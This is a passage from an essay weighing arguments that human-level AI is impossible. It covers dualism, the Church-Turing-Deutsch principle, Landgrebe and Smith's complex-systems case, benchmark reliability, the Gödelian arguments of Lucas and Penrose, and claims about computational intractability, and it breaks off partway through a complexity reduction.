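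The main evidence against dualism is that strokes, alcohol and anaesthetics change or stop people's reasoning by acting on the brain. A dualist can reply that the soul uses the brain as a pianist uses a piano, so damage to the instrument spoils the music. But if a soul decides what someone says, it must at some point move matter in the brain in a way that ordinary physics doesn't explain, and neuroscientists have found no sign of this.

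Many modern dualists agree that the brain produces behaviour and claim only that conscious experience is not physical. They can accept the existence argument, because AGI is defined by what a machine can do, whether or not it is conscious.

Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026) objects that a definition of intelligence begs the question if a mere simulation would meet it. The objection is fair against anyone who uses such a definition to prove that machines really think. It matters less when AGI is defined by tasks, because whether a proof is valid or a diagnosis is correct doesn't depend on what went on inside the machine that produced it.

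The philosopher John Searle denied that running a program could be enough for understanding, though he considered the brain a machine. Others suspect that the brain uses unknown physics that no computer can reproduce. Such physics would rule out AGI on a computer, but engineers might still build another kind of machine that used it.

### The Church-Turing-Deutsch principle

AGI doesn't have to run on a computer, but nearly everyone trying to build it uses one. The usual reason for thinking a computer could be enough is the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle.

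In the 1930s Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proposed that one simple type of machine could carry out any step-by-step procedure. Turing conceded that his arguments were "appeals to intuition" (Nielsen, 2015, *The Physical Origin of Universal Computing*). Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, turned the proposal into a claim about physics by stating that a universal computer operating by finite means can perfectly simulate every finite physical system.

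A simulation is perfect in this sense if, whenever the computer and the system are prepared in corresponding ways, every possible measurement gives the same outcomes with the same probabilities for both. A machine operates by finite means if each step changes only a finite part of it, depends only on a finite part, and follows a rule that someone could write down in full.

An ordinary computer can't meet this standard in classical physics, because a position can take any value in a continuous range and nobody can enter a number with infinitely many digits. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer, which he argued could perfectly simulate any real finite system, given what physicists know about the forces of nature. An ordinary computer can approximate the same simulations to any chosen accuracy, though often far too slowly to be useful.

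Supporters of AGI can apply the principle to the brain. The brain is a finite physical system, so some program could make a computer respond as a brain does.

Deutsch compares the status of his principle to that of energy conservation. No single experiment could refute his principle, because nobody can try every possible program and show that none simulates a given system. But physicists can check whether their well-tested theories obey it. In his 2012 essay, Deutsch wrote that the universality of computation follows from the known laws of physics.

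Nielsen explains that nobody had derived the principle from the laws of physics, at least in a version that requires the simulation to be efficient. John Preskill and his colleagues had shown how a quantum computer could simulate some simple relatives of the Standard Model, the main theory of particle physics, but not the full theory. It was less clear whether one could simulate general relativity, and nobody can check quantum gravity without a theory of it. The general rules of quantum mechanics don't imply the principle either, because on paper they permit an operation that computes something no algorithm can.

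The principle is therefore a conjecture, but these gaps hardly matter for the brain. They mostly concern black holes and particle collisions, and physicists understand the chemicals and electric currents in a warm brain much better. Even if the principle failed inside the brain, the existence argument would still hold, because it doesn't require the machine to be a computer.

### Landgrebe and Smith's argument

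In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith (2022) argue that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons. Landgrebe founded a German AI company, and Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. They kept the argument in the second edition (2025) and defended it again in October 2026. It has four premises.

1. Human intelligence is a capability of a complex system, the human brain and body.
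2. Engineers can create human-level intelligence only by emulating that system in software.
3. To emulate it, they need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can obtain such a model of a complex system.

Landgrebe and Smith conclude that nobody can build AGI, and they compare building it to building a perpetual motion machine. They argue that faster computers wouldn't help, because a computer can only run a model that somebody already has.

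They use "complex" in a technical sense. They contrast complex systems with "logic systems", such as most engineered devices, whose behaviour people can capture in equations. Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, lists the seven features that they attribute to complex systems:

- The system's parts and boundaries change over time.
- It has different kinds of parts, which interact in different ways.
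- Several of the fundamental forces of physics act in it at once.
- A supply of energy keeps it from settling into equilibrium.
- Its relation to its surroundings keeps changing.
- It is chaotic, so small differences grow into large ones.
- It is non-ergodic, so averages can mislead anyone who tries to predict it.

They think human beings have all seven. Landgrebe and Smith say in *Why machines do not understand* (2023) that a machine can emulate the mind only partially, the way a forecast emulates the weather.

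### Ergodicity

A process is ergodic if its average over one long run equals its average over many separate runs. Rolling a die is ergodic because one person who rolls it a million times gets an average of about 3.5, and so do a million people who each roll once.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, illustrate the opposite with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. Averaged over many players, wealth grows each round by a factor of

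½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05.

But someone who plays for a long time wins about half the rounds, so that player's wealth changes each round by a typical factor of

√(1.5 × 0.6) = √0.9 ≈ 0.949.

The average therefore rises by 5 percent a round while a typical player loses about 5 percent. If everyone starts with $100, the average after 100 rounds is about $13,000, but the typical player has 52 cents. A few extremely lucky players account for the difference, and only about one player in seven finishes ahead.

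The gamble shows that averages can mislead, but it doesn't show that non-ergodic processes are impossible to model. A few lines of code reproduce it exactly, and someone who watched a few hundred rounds could work out the multipliers and estimate the odds. The gamble even becomes ergodic if you track the change in the logarithm of wealth instead of wealth. Each round adds 0.405 or subtracts 0.511, and the average change is −0.053 both for one player over time and across all players.

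Landgrebe and Smith accept that the gamble is simple but say that real complex systems differ because they lack regular, recurring patterns. Their argument then depends on this lack of patterns rather than on non-ergodicity. But human life is full of patterns. People sleep at night, follow rules of grammar and stop at red lights. Landgrebe and Smith themselves grant that language models have captured mostly correct syntax.

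### From ergodicity to machine learning

Most machine learning consists of adjusting a model until it makes few errors on a set of examples. If the model *f* receives an input *xᵢ* whose correct answer is *yᵢ*, a penalty ℓ measures how wrong its answer is. Training reduces the average penalty over *n* examples,

*R̂* = (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*).

Users care about a different quantity, *R*, the average penalty on the cases the model is later used on. *R̂* estimates *R* well if the examples and the later cases come from the same distribution, meaning that each kind of case makes up the same share of both. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so the later cases always come from a different distribution. In that case, even excellent performance in training and testing guarantees nothing about later performance.

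Changes in distribution can make a model fail. For example, one that learned to judge loan applications during a boom may do badly in a recession. But non-ergodicity doesn't imply such a change. In Peters's gamble, the odds and multipliers stay the same forever. And a model without a guarantee may still work, though nobody can be sure of that in advance.

Landgrebe and Smith make a stronger argument about the universal approximation theorem, which supporters of neural networks often cite. The theorem shows that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as anyone likes. They point out that this doesn't show that training will find the right network, or that intelligent behaviour is a fixed function at all. They concede that the theorem does show that networks can represent the function if there is one.

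The biggest difficulty for Landgrebe and Smith's argument is that brains also learn from a limited past and face a future that will be different. They answer that the human brain can respond adequately to new situations without any preparation, which is what they mean by intelligence. But they don't explain how the brain does this, or why a machine couldn't do it the same way. If new situations have enough in common with old ones for a brain to handle them, a machine could learn from the same similarities. If they have nothing in common, it is hard to see how a physical brain could handle them either.

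Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, adds that people don't handle complex systems as well as the argument implies. Nobody can tell whether it will rain on a particular street at 3 p.m. a month from now, so a traveller packs both suntan lotion and an umbrella. Most investors fail to beat the stock market. People mostly get by on rough rules, which a computer can use too. When a hurricane is coming, computer models are arguably the best tools people have.

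### Impossible in principle or in practice

Landgrebe and Smith argue that the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle is only a conjecture and that modern physics doesn't support it. They also say that simulating a brain would require its equations of motion and the starting state of about 10²⁶ particles, which nobody could measure. They add that even an exact simulation would follow only one of many possible histories and couldn't predict the brain's surroundings.

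The reply about measurement limits what they can claim. They write that they don't consider a complex system uncomputable once someone has a model of it, but that such models are unobtainable in practice. They describe themselves as strict materialists, so they accept that human intelligence comes from a physical system. Yet they call AGI mathematically impossible. They have argued only that AGI is impossible in practice, as a galaxy-sized particle collider is, and not in the much stronger sense that a machine that creates energy is impossible.

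Even the weaker claim is doubtful, because a builder probably doesn't need to know the state of every particle. Molecules in a living brain move constantly, and a cup of coffee or a night's sleep rearranges vast numbers of them. The person remains intelligent, so general intelligence can't depend on one exact arrangement.

Simon makes a related distinction between copying one particular thing and making another thing of the same kind. No model can predict exactly which houses a particular hurricane will hit next week, but a model can simulate a realistic hurricane. Similarly, a program might be as intelligent as people are without reproducing every choice a particular person would make. He compares this to the drum machines of the 1980s, which couldn't imitate every nuance of a human drummer but still made music.

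The point about following one history seems to me to count against Landgrebe and Smith, or at least against their conclusion.

An exact simulation of one brain, connected to suitable sensors, would respond as intelligently as the person whose brain it copied. It could do this without predicting its surroundings, since the person can't predict them either.

Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, says the claim that nobody "can" model complex systems could mean either that no known mathematics can do it or that no mathematics ever could. Landgrebe and Smith need the second meaning, and they say the impossibility is like that of the halting problem. Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. But Rapaport finds no comparable proof in their book, which mostly surveys existing methods and explains why each falls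 short.

For the claim about future mathematics, they cite the opinions of physicists, including Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. In the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022), Smith said that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus. That may be true, but calculus was also unforeseen before it was invented. Their book says that complex systems don't fit "any known type of mathematical model", which limits the claim to known mathematics, much as Newcomb limited his case against flight to known substances and known machinery.

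Rapaport is less fair when he says that Landgrebe and Smith demand a perfect model. As Simon points out, they define an adequate model as one accurate enough for its purpose. But in some passages they do set a very high standard, such as when they ask for self-driving cars to be as reliable as mathematical proof. Human drivers don't meet that standard. If the purpose is only to match fallible humans, Landgrebe and Smith have to show that even a model accurate enough for that is impossible to build, and they haven't said how accurate it would need to be.

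### Whether builders need a model of the brain

The argument's weakest premise is probably that engineers must emulate the brain. Evolution produced human intelligence without a model of anything. Nervous systems varied, and animals with better ones left more offspring.

People also build things before they can model them. Steam engines had been pumping water out of mines for about a century when Carnot worked out the limit on their efficiency. Landgrebe and Smith give turbulence as one of the simplest examples of a complex system that mathematics can't adequately model, yet aeroplanes fly through turbulent air every day. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." Rapaport also compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who argues that people can reach the Moon only by ladder, and that no ladder is long enough.

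A useful model can also leave out most of the detail. Rapaport borrows an example from the physicist Frank Wilczek, who notes that a hot-air balloonist can rely on the temperature and pressure of the gas without knowing what each atom is doing. Nobody yet knows which details of the brain matter for intelligence, but it would be surprising if all of them did.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that engineers couldn't copy evolution's method because a machine's designers fix the range of states it can be in. They are right that no one could rerun the history of life on a computer. But machine learning already resembles evolution in one important way. Engineers choose a goal and a procedure for improving the system, and the procedure finds a solution that none of them wrote down or could have predicted.

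Simon also doubts that computers lack the features of complex systems. While a neural network is training, its internal settings keep changing, and where they end up can depend on where they started, so the process is non-ergodic. Training can also be chaotic or close to it. He also mentions the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on and off by a few simple rules, yet often the only way to find out what a pattern will do is to run it. If intelligence does require complexity, computers might be able to provide it.

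Rapaport shows that Landgrebe and Smith haven't ruled out every route to AGI, but he doesn't show that any particular route would work. In 2023 he thought that statistical learning alone would not produce AGI, and he hoped that researchers could combine it with older methods based on explicit rules.

### What benchmarks can show

Many people believe in AGI because of test scores rather than arguments about physics, so Landgrebe and Smith also criticise benchmarks, the standard sets of problems that developers use to compare models.

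Their main example is SWE-bench, a collection of 2,294 real problems from open-source software projects. A model solves a problem if its changes to the code pass the project's tests. Leading models were scoring nearly 80 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people had checked, when OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's researchers had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. They also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, presumably because these were in their training data.

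Memorised solutions make a model look better than it is, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct answers, which makes it look worse. The researchers had also chosen problems that the model tended to fail. The audit therefore showed that the benchmark was unreliable, but not that models were worse at programming than their scores suggested.

Leading models scored only about 23 percent on SWE-bench Pro when it came out, while comparable models scored above 70 percent on the older test. SWE-bench Pro includes code that is not public. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that its problems were also longer and harder, so memorisation explains only part of the gap.

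Landgrebe and Smith describe similar problems in other evaluations. When researchers hid wrong options in multiple-choice questions, some commercial models could guess the missing options, which suggests that they had seen the questions before. Models that grade other models tend to favour long answers and can be swayed by citations and formatting. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. Landgrebe and Smith relate these problems to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

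Their criticism is a good reason to distrust a small difference between two scores, or a high score on an old public test. It applies much less to a new proof or a new working program, since a model can't have memorised a solution that didn't exist. They also say that language models are very effective in software engineering when people carefully review the output.

Landgrebe and Smith recognise that bad benchmarks don't prove their view. A faulty test leaves open whether a machine has an ability, so it can't show that every future machine will lack it. They also accept that models still perform measurably, though less well, on tests designed to prevent memorisation.

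They do make a testable prediction, which is that machines can't cope with new problems unlike anything in their training data. Steady success on such problems would be strong evidence against their view. Failure would be harder to interpret, because it could reflect a weakness of the particular machines tested.

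## Arguments from Gödel's theorem and uncomputability

Rapaport found no proof in Landgrebe and Smith's book that AGI is impossible. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose started from a proven result, Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, and argued that it implies human minds can do something no computer can.

### Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference so exact that a computer could check any proof in it. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, the first theorem is that every consistent formal system capable of a certain amount of arithmetic has statements it can neither prove nor disprove.

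Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number, much as a computer stores text as numbers. Whether something is a valid proof then becomes a question about numbers, which the system can express. He used this to build a sentence G that amounts to "G has no proof in this system". G refers to itself by describing how to calculate its own code number, because inserting the number directly would change the sentence. A similar method lets an English sentence refer to itself without using the words "this sentence": "has no proof when it follows its own quotation" has no proof when it follows its own quotation.

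If a system F could prove G, it could also check that proof by arithmetic, and so prove that G has a proof. But that is the negation of G, so F would be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore can't prove G, which is what G claims, so G is true. The logician Solomon Feferman notes in *Penrose's Gödelian argument* that showing F can't disprove G either requires a slightly stronger assumption than consistency.

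Most of this reasoning can be carried out in F, so F can prove that if F is consistent, then G is true. If F could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G, which F can't do if it is consistent. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second theorem.

### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell which is which in every case.

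1. Suppose a program H could always tell whether a given program halts on a given input.
2. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program halts when its input is its own text. If it does, D runs forever. If it doesn't, D halts.
3. Now give D its own text. If H predicts that D will halt, D runs forever, and if H predicts that D will run forever, D halts. H is wrong either way, so H can't exist.

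The halting problem is therefore uncomputable, so no algorithm can solve every case, however long it runs. Many individual cases are easy, but some are as hard as unsolved problems in mathematics. For example, a program could check each even number above 2 and halt if it found one that isn't the sum of two primes. Knowing whether that program ever halts would settle Goldbach's conjecture.

Gödel's result, or a close relative of it, follows from Turing's. A formal system is sound if it proves only true statements. If a sound system could prove every true statement of the form "this program never halts", a computer could solve the halting problem by running a program while searching for a proof that it never halts. Eventually either the program would halt or the search would find a proof. Turing showed that no computer can solve the halting problem, so every sound system has some true statements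 of this form that it cannot prove.

Gödel's theorem and the undecidability of the halting problem are not results about people, and nobody has a method for solving every case of the halting problem. To conclude from these results that AGI is impossible, one also needs a premise about what human mathematicians can do.

### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued as follows.

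1. A machine has a fixed set of starting assumptions and types of operation, so the truths it can produce are the theorems of some formal system.
2. If that system is consistent and can do arithmetic, the machine can't produce its Gödel sentence as true.
3. A human being can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the sentence is true.
4. So no machine can do everything that a human mind can.

An engineer could add the missing sentence as a new axiom, but that would create a different machine with a new Gödel sentence. Adding a rule that supplies each new Gödel sentence automatically doesn't help, because the machine with that rule also has one. Lucas compared the dispute to a game in which his opponent has to go first and name a particular machine.

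Even if Lucas's argument is right, it doesn't rule out AGI. He expected machines to outdo people in nearly every respect, and he conceded that the question they can't answer is "niggling". A machine that failed only on that question could still match a well-educated adult on all ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues score. Lucas also thought people might one day create a mind by building a very complicated system of valves and relays. He wouldn't have called it a machine, since nobody could work out its behaviour from its parts, but it would meet any definition of AGI based on tasks.

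### What a mathematician can know

The third premise is the weak one. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true *if* the system is consistent, and the system can prove that conditional too. To establish G itself, which the machine cannot prove, the mathematician has to know that the machine's system is consistent.

People have good grounds for thinking that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, but the system in question is supposed to capture everything a human mind can prove. It might be as complex as the brain itself, as the philosopher David Chalmers points out in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995). There is no reason to think that anyone could see that such a system is consistent. Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967 that people might not even understand it well enough to write down its Gödel sentence. Lucas replied that other mathematicians and computers could help, according to the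 Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*. They might well help him write the sentence down, but he would still have to know that it was true.

Lucas could argue that if he is the machine and knows that he is consistent, then the machine is consistent. But people contradict themselves, and the philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that human beings might be inconsistent machines. An inconsistent system can prove anything, including its Gödel sentence, so the argument from Gödel's theorem wouldn't apply to it.

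Lucas answered that human inconsistencies are mistakes, which people withdraw when they notice them, and that someone who really accepted contradictions would be willing to assert anything. This describes careful people fairly, but it doesn't show that their methods are free of contradictions they haven't noticed. Gottlob Frege, for example, thought he had based arithmetic on secure logical principles until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902. Lucas also argued that people have to assume their own consistency to think at all. Perhaps they do, but an assumption that everyone has to make can still be false, and a machine could make it too.

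In 1962, C. H. Whiteley applied Lucas's argument to Lucas himself, using the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, but if he doesn't assert it, it is true and everyone else can say so. Being unable to consistently assert a truth about oneself therefore apparently doesn't show that one is a machine.

### Penrose's two arguments

Penrose defended a more careful version in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He first concludes that mathematicians don't find truths by following an algorithm that they could know to be sound, and Chalmers agrees. But mathematicians might still be following a sound algorithm without being able to know that it is sound, so this conclusion does not rule out AGI.

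Penrose thinks this very unlikely. A formal system consists of axioms and rules, and he argues that mathematicians would hardly rely on rules whose validity they couldn't see. Chalmers replies that a simulation of a brain wouldn't look like a list of axioms and rules. Logicians can convert any program into that form, but the resulting rules may be as complicated and hard to assess as the original program.

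In his reply to nine critics, Penrose (1996) asks where such an algorithm could have come from. It would have to handle mathematics far beyond the standard axioms of set theory, which gave our remote ancestors no advantage. He finds it more plausible that evolution favoured a general capacity for understanding, and that this capacity isn't computational. Evolution does seem to have favoured a general capacity, but nothing in the evolutionary argument shows that it isn't computational. A general ability to reason could be computational and still turn out to be useful for set theory. Penrose adds that if engineers built a mathematical robot, they would at least know the procedure that had produced it. Engineers do know how they train today's neural networks, but this knowledge doesn't let them see that everything a trained network asserts is true.

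His second argument avoids the need to inspect the system. In outline, a mathematician reasons:

1. Suppose that my methods of proof are exactly those of some formal system F.
2. My methods are sound, so F is sound. The larger system F′, which is F plus the statement "I am F", must be sound too.
3. So the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, and F′ can't prove it.
4. But I have just derived that sentence from the assumption that I am F, which is precisely the kind of thing F′ should be able to do.
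5. This is a contradiction, so I am not F. The same goes for any other formal system.

Chalmers considers this argument much better than its predecessors, but he finds a fault in step 2, where the mathematician is certain of being sound. He argues that this certainty alone leads to a contradiction. Take a reasoner who is certain of being consistent, and let S be the sentence "I do not believe S". If the reasoner believed S, they would notice that they believed it, and would also believe that they didn't. A consistent reasoner therefore doesn't believe S. Being certain of their consistency, the reasoner concludes "I do not believe S". But that is S, so they now believe it and have contradicted themselves. Since the contradiction arises for any mind with this certainty, Penrose can't use it to show that the mind isn't a computer.

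Penrose replied that he needs soundness only for statements that a particular program never halts, and S isn't one of these. He described an imaginary being that judges only such statements and is always right. This being can't be a computer, and it can trust its own judgments without contradiction.

I think this answers Chalmers's contradiction but leaves the premise unsupported. A consistent computer program of the relevant kind can't prove its own consistency. Claiming that mathematicians can be certain of theirs, even for this restricted class of statements, comes close to assuming that they aren't computer programs, which is what the argument was meant to prove. Penrose warns that if mathematical reasoning were unsound, science would collapse. His critics can reply, without calling it unsound, that people trust it on very good evidence, short of certainty.

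Feferman also found a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but he concluded that Penrose's argument did nothing to strengthen that view. He listed a series of technical errors in Penrose's logic, though he thought correcting them wouldn't affect the main argument. Gödel was more cautious than Penrose. In a 1951 lecture, he concluded that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine or some problems about whole-number equations are absolutely unsolvable, but the theorem doesn't establish which is true.

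### Real and ideal mathematicians

Penrose accepts that mathematicians make mistakes, but he says that the mistakes are correctable and that his arguments concern what people could in principle come to see. His arguments are therefore about an ideal mathematician who has unlimited time and eventually corrects every error, whereas AGI only has to match real mathematicians.

He considers the possibility that real mathematicians are computational even though the ideal they aim at is not. He admits that this may seem reasonable, but is puzzled by how they could strive for such an ideal. Computers, however, can also approach an uncomputable goal. A computer that runs every program for longer and longer will eventually find any given program that halts, though it has no general way to tell which of the programs still running will never halt.

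### Proofs found by machines

Feferman agreed with Penrose on one point, that machines can't share the understanding that goes into real mathematical work. He had in mind a mechanical method that generates every possible proof in turn until one ends with the desired theorem. He wrote that mathematicians instead find proofs by a mixture of rough reasoning, insight and inspiration for which there are no general rules.

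By late 2026 machines were finding such proofs. OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The following month Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which had been an open problem since the late 1970s (Scott Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, November 2026). The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent of a square table of numbers grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table. The permanent is calculated by the same rule as the determinant, but with every minus sign changed to a plus. All of these proofs have versions in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

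The models didn't find these proofs by trying every possible string of symbols, since even a ten-symbol alphabet gives 10¹⁰⁰⁰ strings a thousand symbols long. So either machines can have mathematical insight, or people don't need it to prove major theorems. AGI is defined by the tasks a system can perform, so whether the machines understand their proofs matters little here.

Penrose also underestimated how well computers would converse. *Shadows of the Mind* contains an imaginary conversation with a robot mathematician, and in 1996 he wrote that he certainly didn't believe a computer-controlled robot could talk so fluently and intelligently. Language models now routinely hold conversations like that, including about Gödel's theorem.

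None of this affects the strict logical argument. A proof that Lean accepts is a proof in a formal system, so a program that listed all such proofs would eventually have reached these, given an enormous amount of time, and Gödel's theorem never implied otherwise. The theorem concerns a sentence tailored to each machine, which a consistent machine can't prove however many famous conjectures it settles. Lucas could therefore accept every AI proof of 2026 without revising his paper. His argument still fails because nobody has shown that people can do any better with a sentence tailored to them.

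### Quantum processes in the brain

Penrose is convinced that mathematical understanding comes from the brain and isn't computational, so he infers that physics must include something no computer can simulate. Ordinary quantum randomness doesn't qualify, because a computer with a source of random numbers can produce outcomes with the same probabilities.

He looks for the missing ingredient in an unsolved problem of quantum theory. A particle can be in a superposition, a combination of several states at once, yet a measurement finds only one of them, and physicists disagree about how this happens. Penrose proposes that a superposition of two arrangements of matter is also a superposition of two shapes of spacetime, and that this is unstable. It lasts for a time of roughly

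*τ* ≈ *ħ*/*E*,

where *E* is a measure of the gravitational difference between the two arrangements. For it to last a tenth of a second, *E* would have to be about 10⁻³³ joules. Nature then selects one of the arrangements, and Penrose suggests that no algorithm could calculate which.

Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff proposed that this process takes place in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. They suggested that the tubes' protein molecules enter a joint superposition of different shapes, and that its collapse adjusts the connections between thousands of neurons at once.

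Penrose acknowledged that the theory he needs hasn't been discovered and that his reasons for expecting it to be non-computable are "far from conclusive". His argument also requires more than a non-computable process in the brain. Even if the brain contained something that solved the halting problem, Gödel's reasoning would also apply to a computer equipped with such a device. By Penrose's argument, the mind would then have to surpass that computer too, and every more powerful device in a long series after it.

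The physical evidence is mostly unfavourable. Superpositions are fragile and tend to break down quickly in warm, wet environments like the brain. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark estimated that a superposition in a microtubule would last about 10⁻¹³ seconds. A nerve impulse takes about a millisecond, ten billion times longer. Hameroff and two colleagues changed several of Tegmark's assumptions and got between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ seconds, still shorter than a nerve impulse. Penrose had already conceded that it was hard to see how a superposition could last in microtubules, and harder to see how it could spread from one neuron to the next.

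Experiments can test for the collapse itself. In its simplest form, gravitational collapse should make charged particles jitter and give off faint radiation. Sandro Donadi and colleagues looked for this radiation deep under the Gran Sasso mountain and reported in 2020 that they had found too little for the simplest form to be correct. Versions that produce less radiation, or none, remain possible.

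On the other side, Michael Wiest and colleagues reported in 2024 that rats took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic gas if they were first given a drug that binds to microtubules. This suggests that microtubules are involved in anaesthesia. It is much weaker evidence that they hold quantum superpositions, and weaker still that those superpositions do anything uncomputable.

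If Penrose is right, neither ordinary nor quantum computers could run an AGI, but engineers might still build a machine that used the same physics as the brain. The computer scientist John McCarthy (1995), in *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs*, took Penrose to be claiming that nobody can construct an artificial mind without new physics, which is a claim about the parts such a machine would need.

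### Proofs against universal competence

Some recent arguments define AGI as competence at everything, without comparing machines to human insight. According to one from 2025, called the "infinite choice barrier", for any algorithm that has to make decisions over a suitably infinite range of problems, and any margin of error, however large, there is some problem on which the algorithm misses the best answer by at least that margin.

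The proof relies on Rice's theorem, a generalisation of Turing's result. The theorem shows that if some programs have a given behavioural property and others don't, no program can reliably tell from the text of other programs which of them have it. The proof applies the theorem to the property "makes nearly optimal decisions everywhere" and concludes that no program has it, which doesn't follow. For example, no program can reliably identify the programs that print 0 whatever their input, but such a program can be written in a single line.

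A version of the conclusion is still true for a simpler reason. If the problems include every case of the halting problem, Turing's proof guarantees that any algorithm that always answers will get some of them wrong, and the penalty for a wrong answer can be arbitrarily large. By that standard, no human is competent at everything either. The argument's defence is that people sometimes decide questions that no algorithm can settle, though they may decide wrongly. A machine can make the same kind of guess, with the same risk of error.

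The second part of the argument is that Einstein formed a new concept when he gave up absolute time, and that an algorithm with a fixed set of symbols could never do this. But Einstein published the idea in German, using an existing alphabet. New concepts come from new combinations of old symbols, which computers can also produce.

*The Relativity of AGI* argues that the criterion "able to solve any problem" is either impossible to meet, because some problems are uncomputable, or empty, because its meaning depends entirely on which problems are counted. It therefore defines AGI relative to a stated set of tasks, a rule for how often each occurs, and limits on time and computing power. It holds that without these, a claim that some system is AGI is undefined rather than false.

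One of its theorems is that a system can stop qualifying as AGI when the mix of tasks changes. Suppose AGI requires success on 95 percent of tasks, and a system passes. If someone replaces a random tenth of the tasks with ones that the system always fails, it can succeed on at most 90 percent and no longer qualifies. The paper says that arbitrarily small changes can have this effect, but its proof needs a change larger than the permitted rate of failure, here 5 percent. A smaller change is enough only if the system was barely passing. The theorem also applies equally to people. For example, a good lawyer who knows no Finnish would fall below the threshold if a tenth of the cases were in Finnish.

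*The Relativity of AGI* accepts this, and notes that humans don't satisfy any formal notion of generality. It also uses Rice's theorem, correctly this time, to argue that no program can correctly determine, for every possible system, whether it is AGI. A system could still be AGI without such a program to certify it. People aren't certified that way either, and universities test them on a sample of questions.

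## Arguments that AGI would need too much computation or energy

Some problems can be solved by an algorithm, but the algorithm would take longer than the age of the universe to finish. Several critics think that building AGI is such a problem, or that it would take more chips and electricity than anyone can supply. Unlike Lucas and Penrose, they don't have to claim that people can do anything uncomputable.

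### Learning to behave like a person

The most formal argument comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who tries to build a human-like AI with machine learning under ideal conditions. She can keep drawing examples from a distribution *D* of pairs (*s*, *b*), where *s* is a situation and *b* is something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented.

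Situations are strings of *n* bits, and her memory holds programs of at most *K* bits. She has to find a program *A* for which

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*).

*B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ contains those that people might show in situation *s*. The fraction is therefore the chance that a random guess looks human. The margin ε(*n*) can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. If there are two possible behaviours, only one of them is human-like, and the margin is 1/*n*², then a program for 100-bit situations passes if it is right 50.01 percent of the time. Dr Ingenia also doesn't have to succeed on every attempt. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning and argue that it is intractable.

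### The reduction

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, *n*. On a computer that does 10¹⁸ steps a second, an algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps would run for about a thousandth of a second when *n* = 50 and about 40,000 years when *n* = 100. An algorithm that takes *n*³ steps would finish in a trillionth of a second when *n* = 100.

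The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is yes. For example, a computer can quickly check that a proposed school timetable has no clashes, even if finding such a timetable is hard. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a fast algorithm, but nobody has proved it, so arguments that a problem is intractable because it is NP-hard depend on that belief being true.

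Van Rooij and colleagues start their proof from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara showed to be intractable in 2022. The input consists of random strings of *n* bits, each labelled 0 or 1, with a guarantee that either some efficient program of at most *k* bits predicts every label correctly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to determine which is true.

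1. Suppose a fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.
2. Give it the labelled strings, treating each string as a situation and its label as the human behaviour.
3. Test the program it produces on new strings. Repeat this a moderate number of times and keep the best program.
4. If that program clearly beats guessing, a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, then almost certainly none does.

A fast method for AI-by-Learning would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly too, so if Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, AI-by-Learning must be as well.

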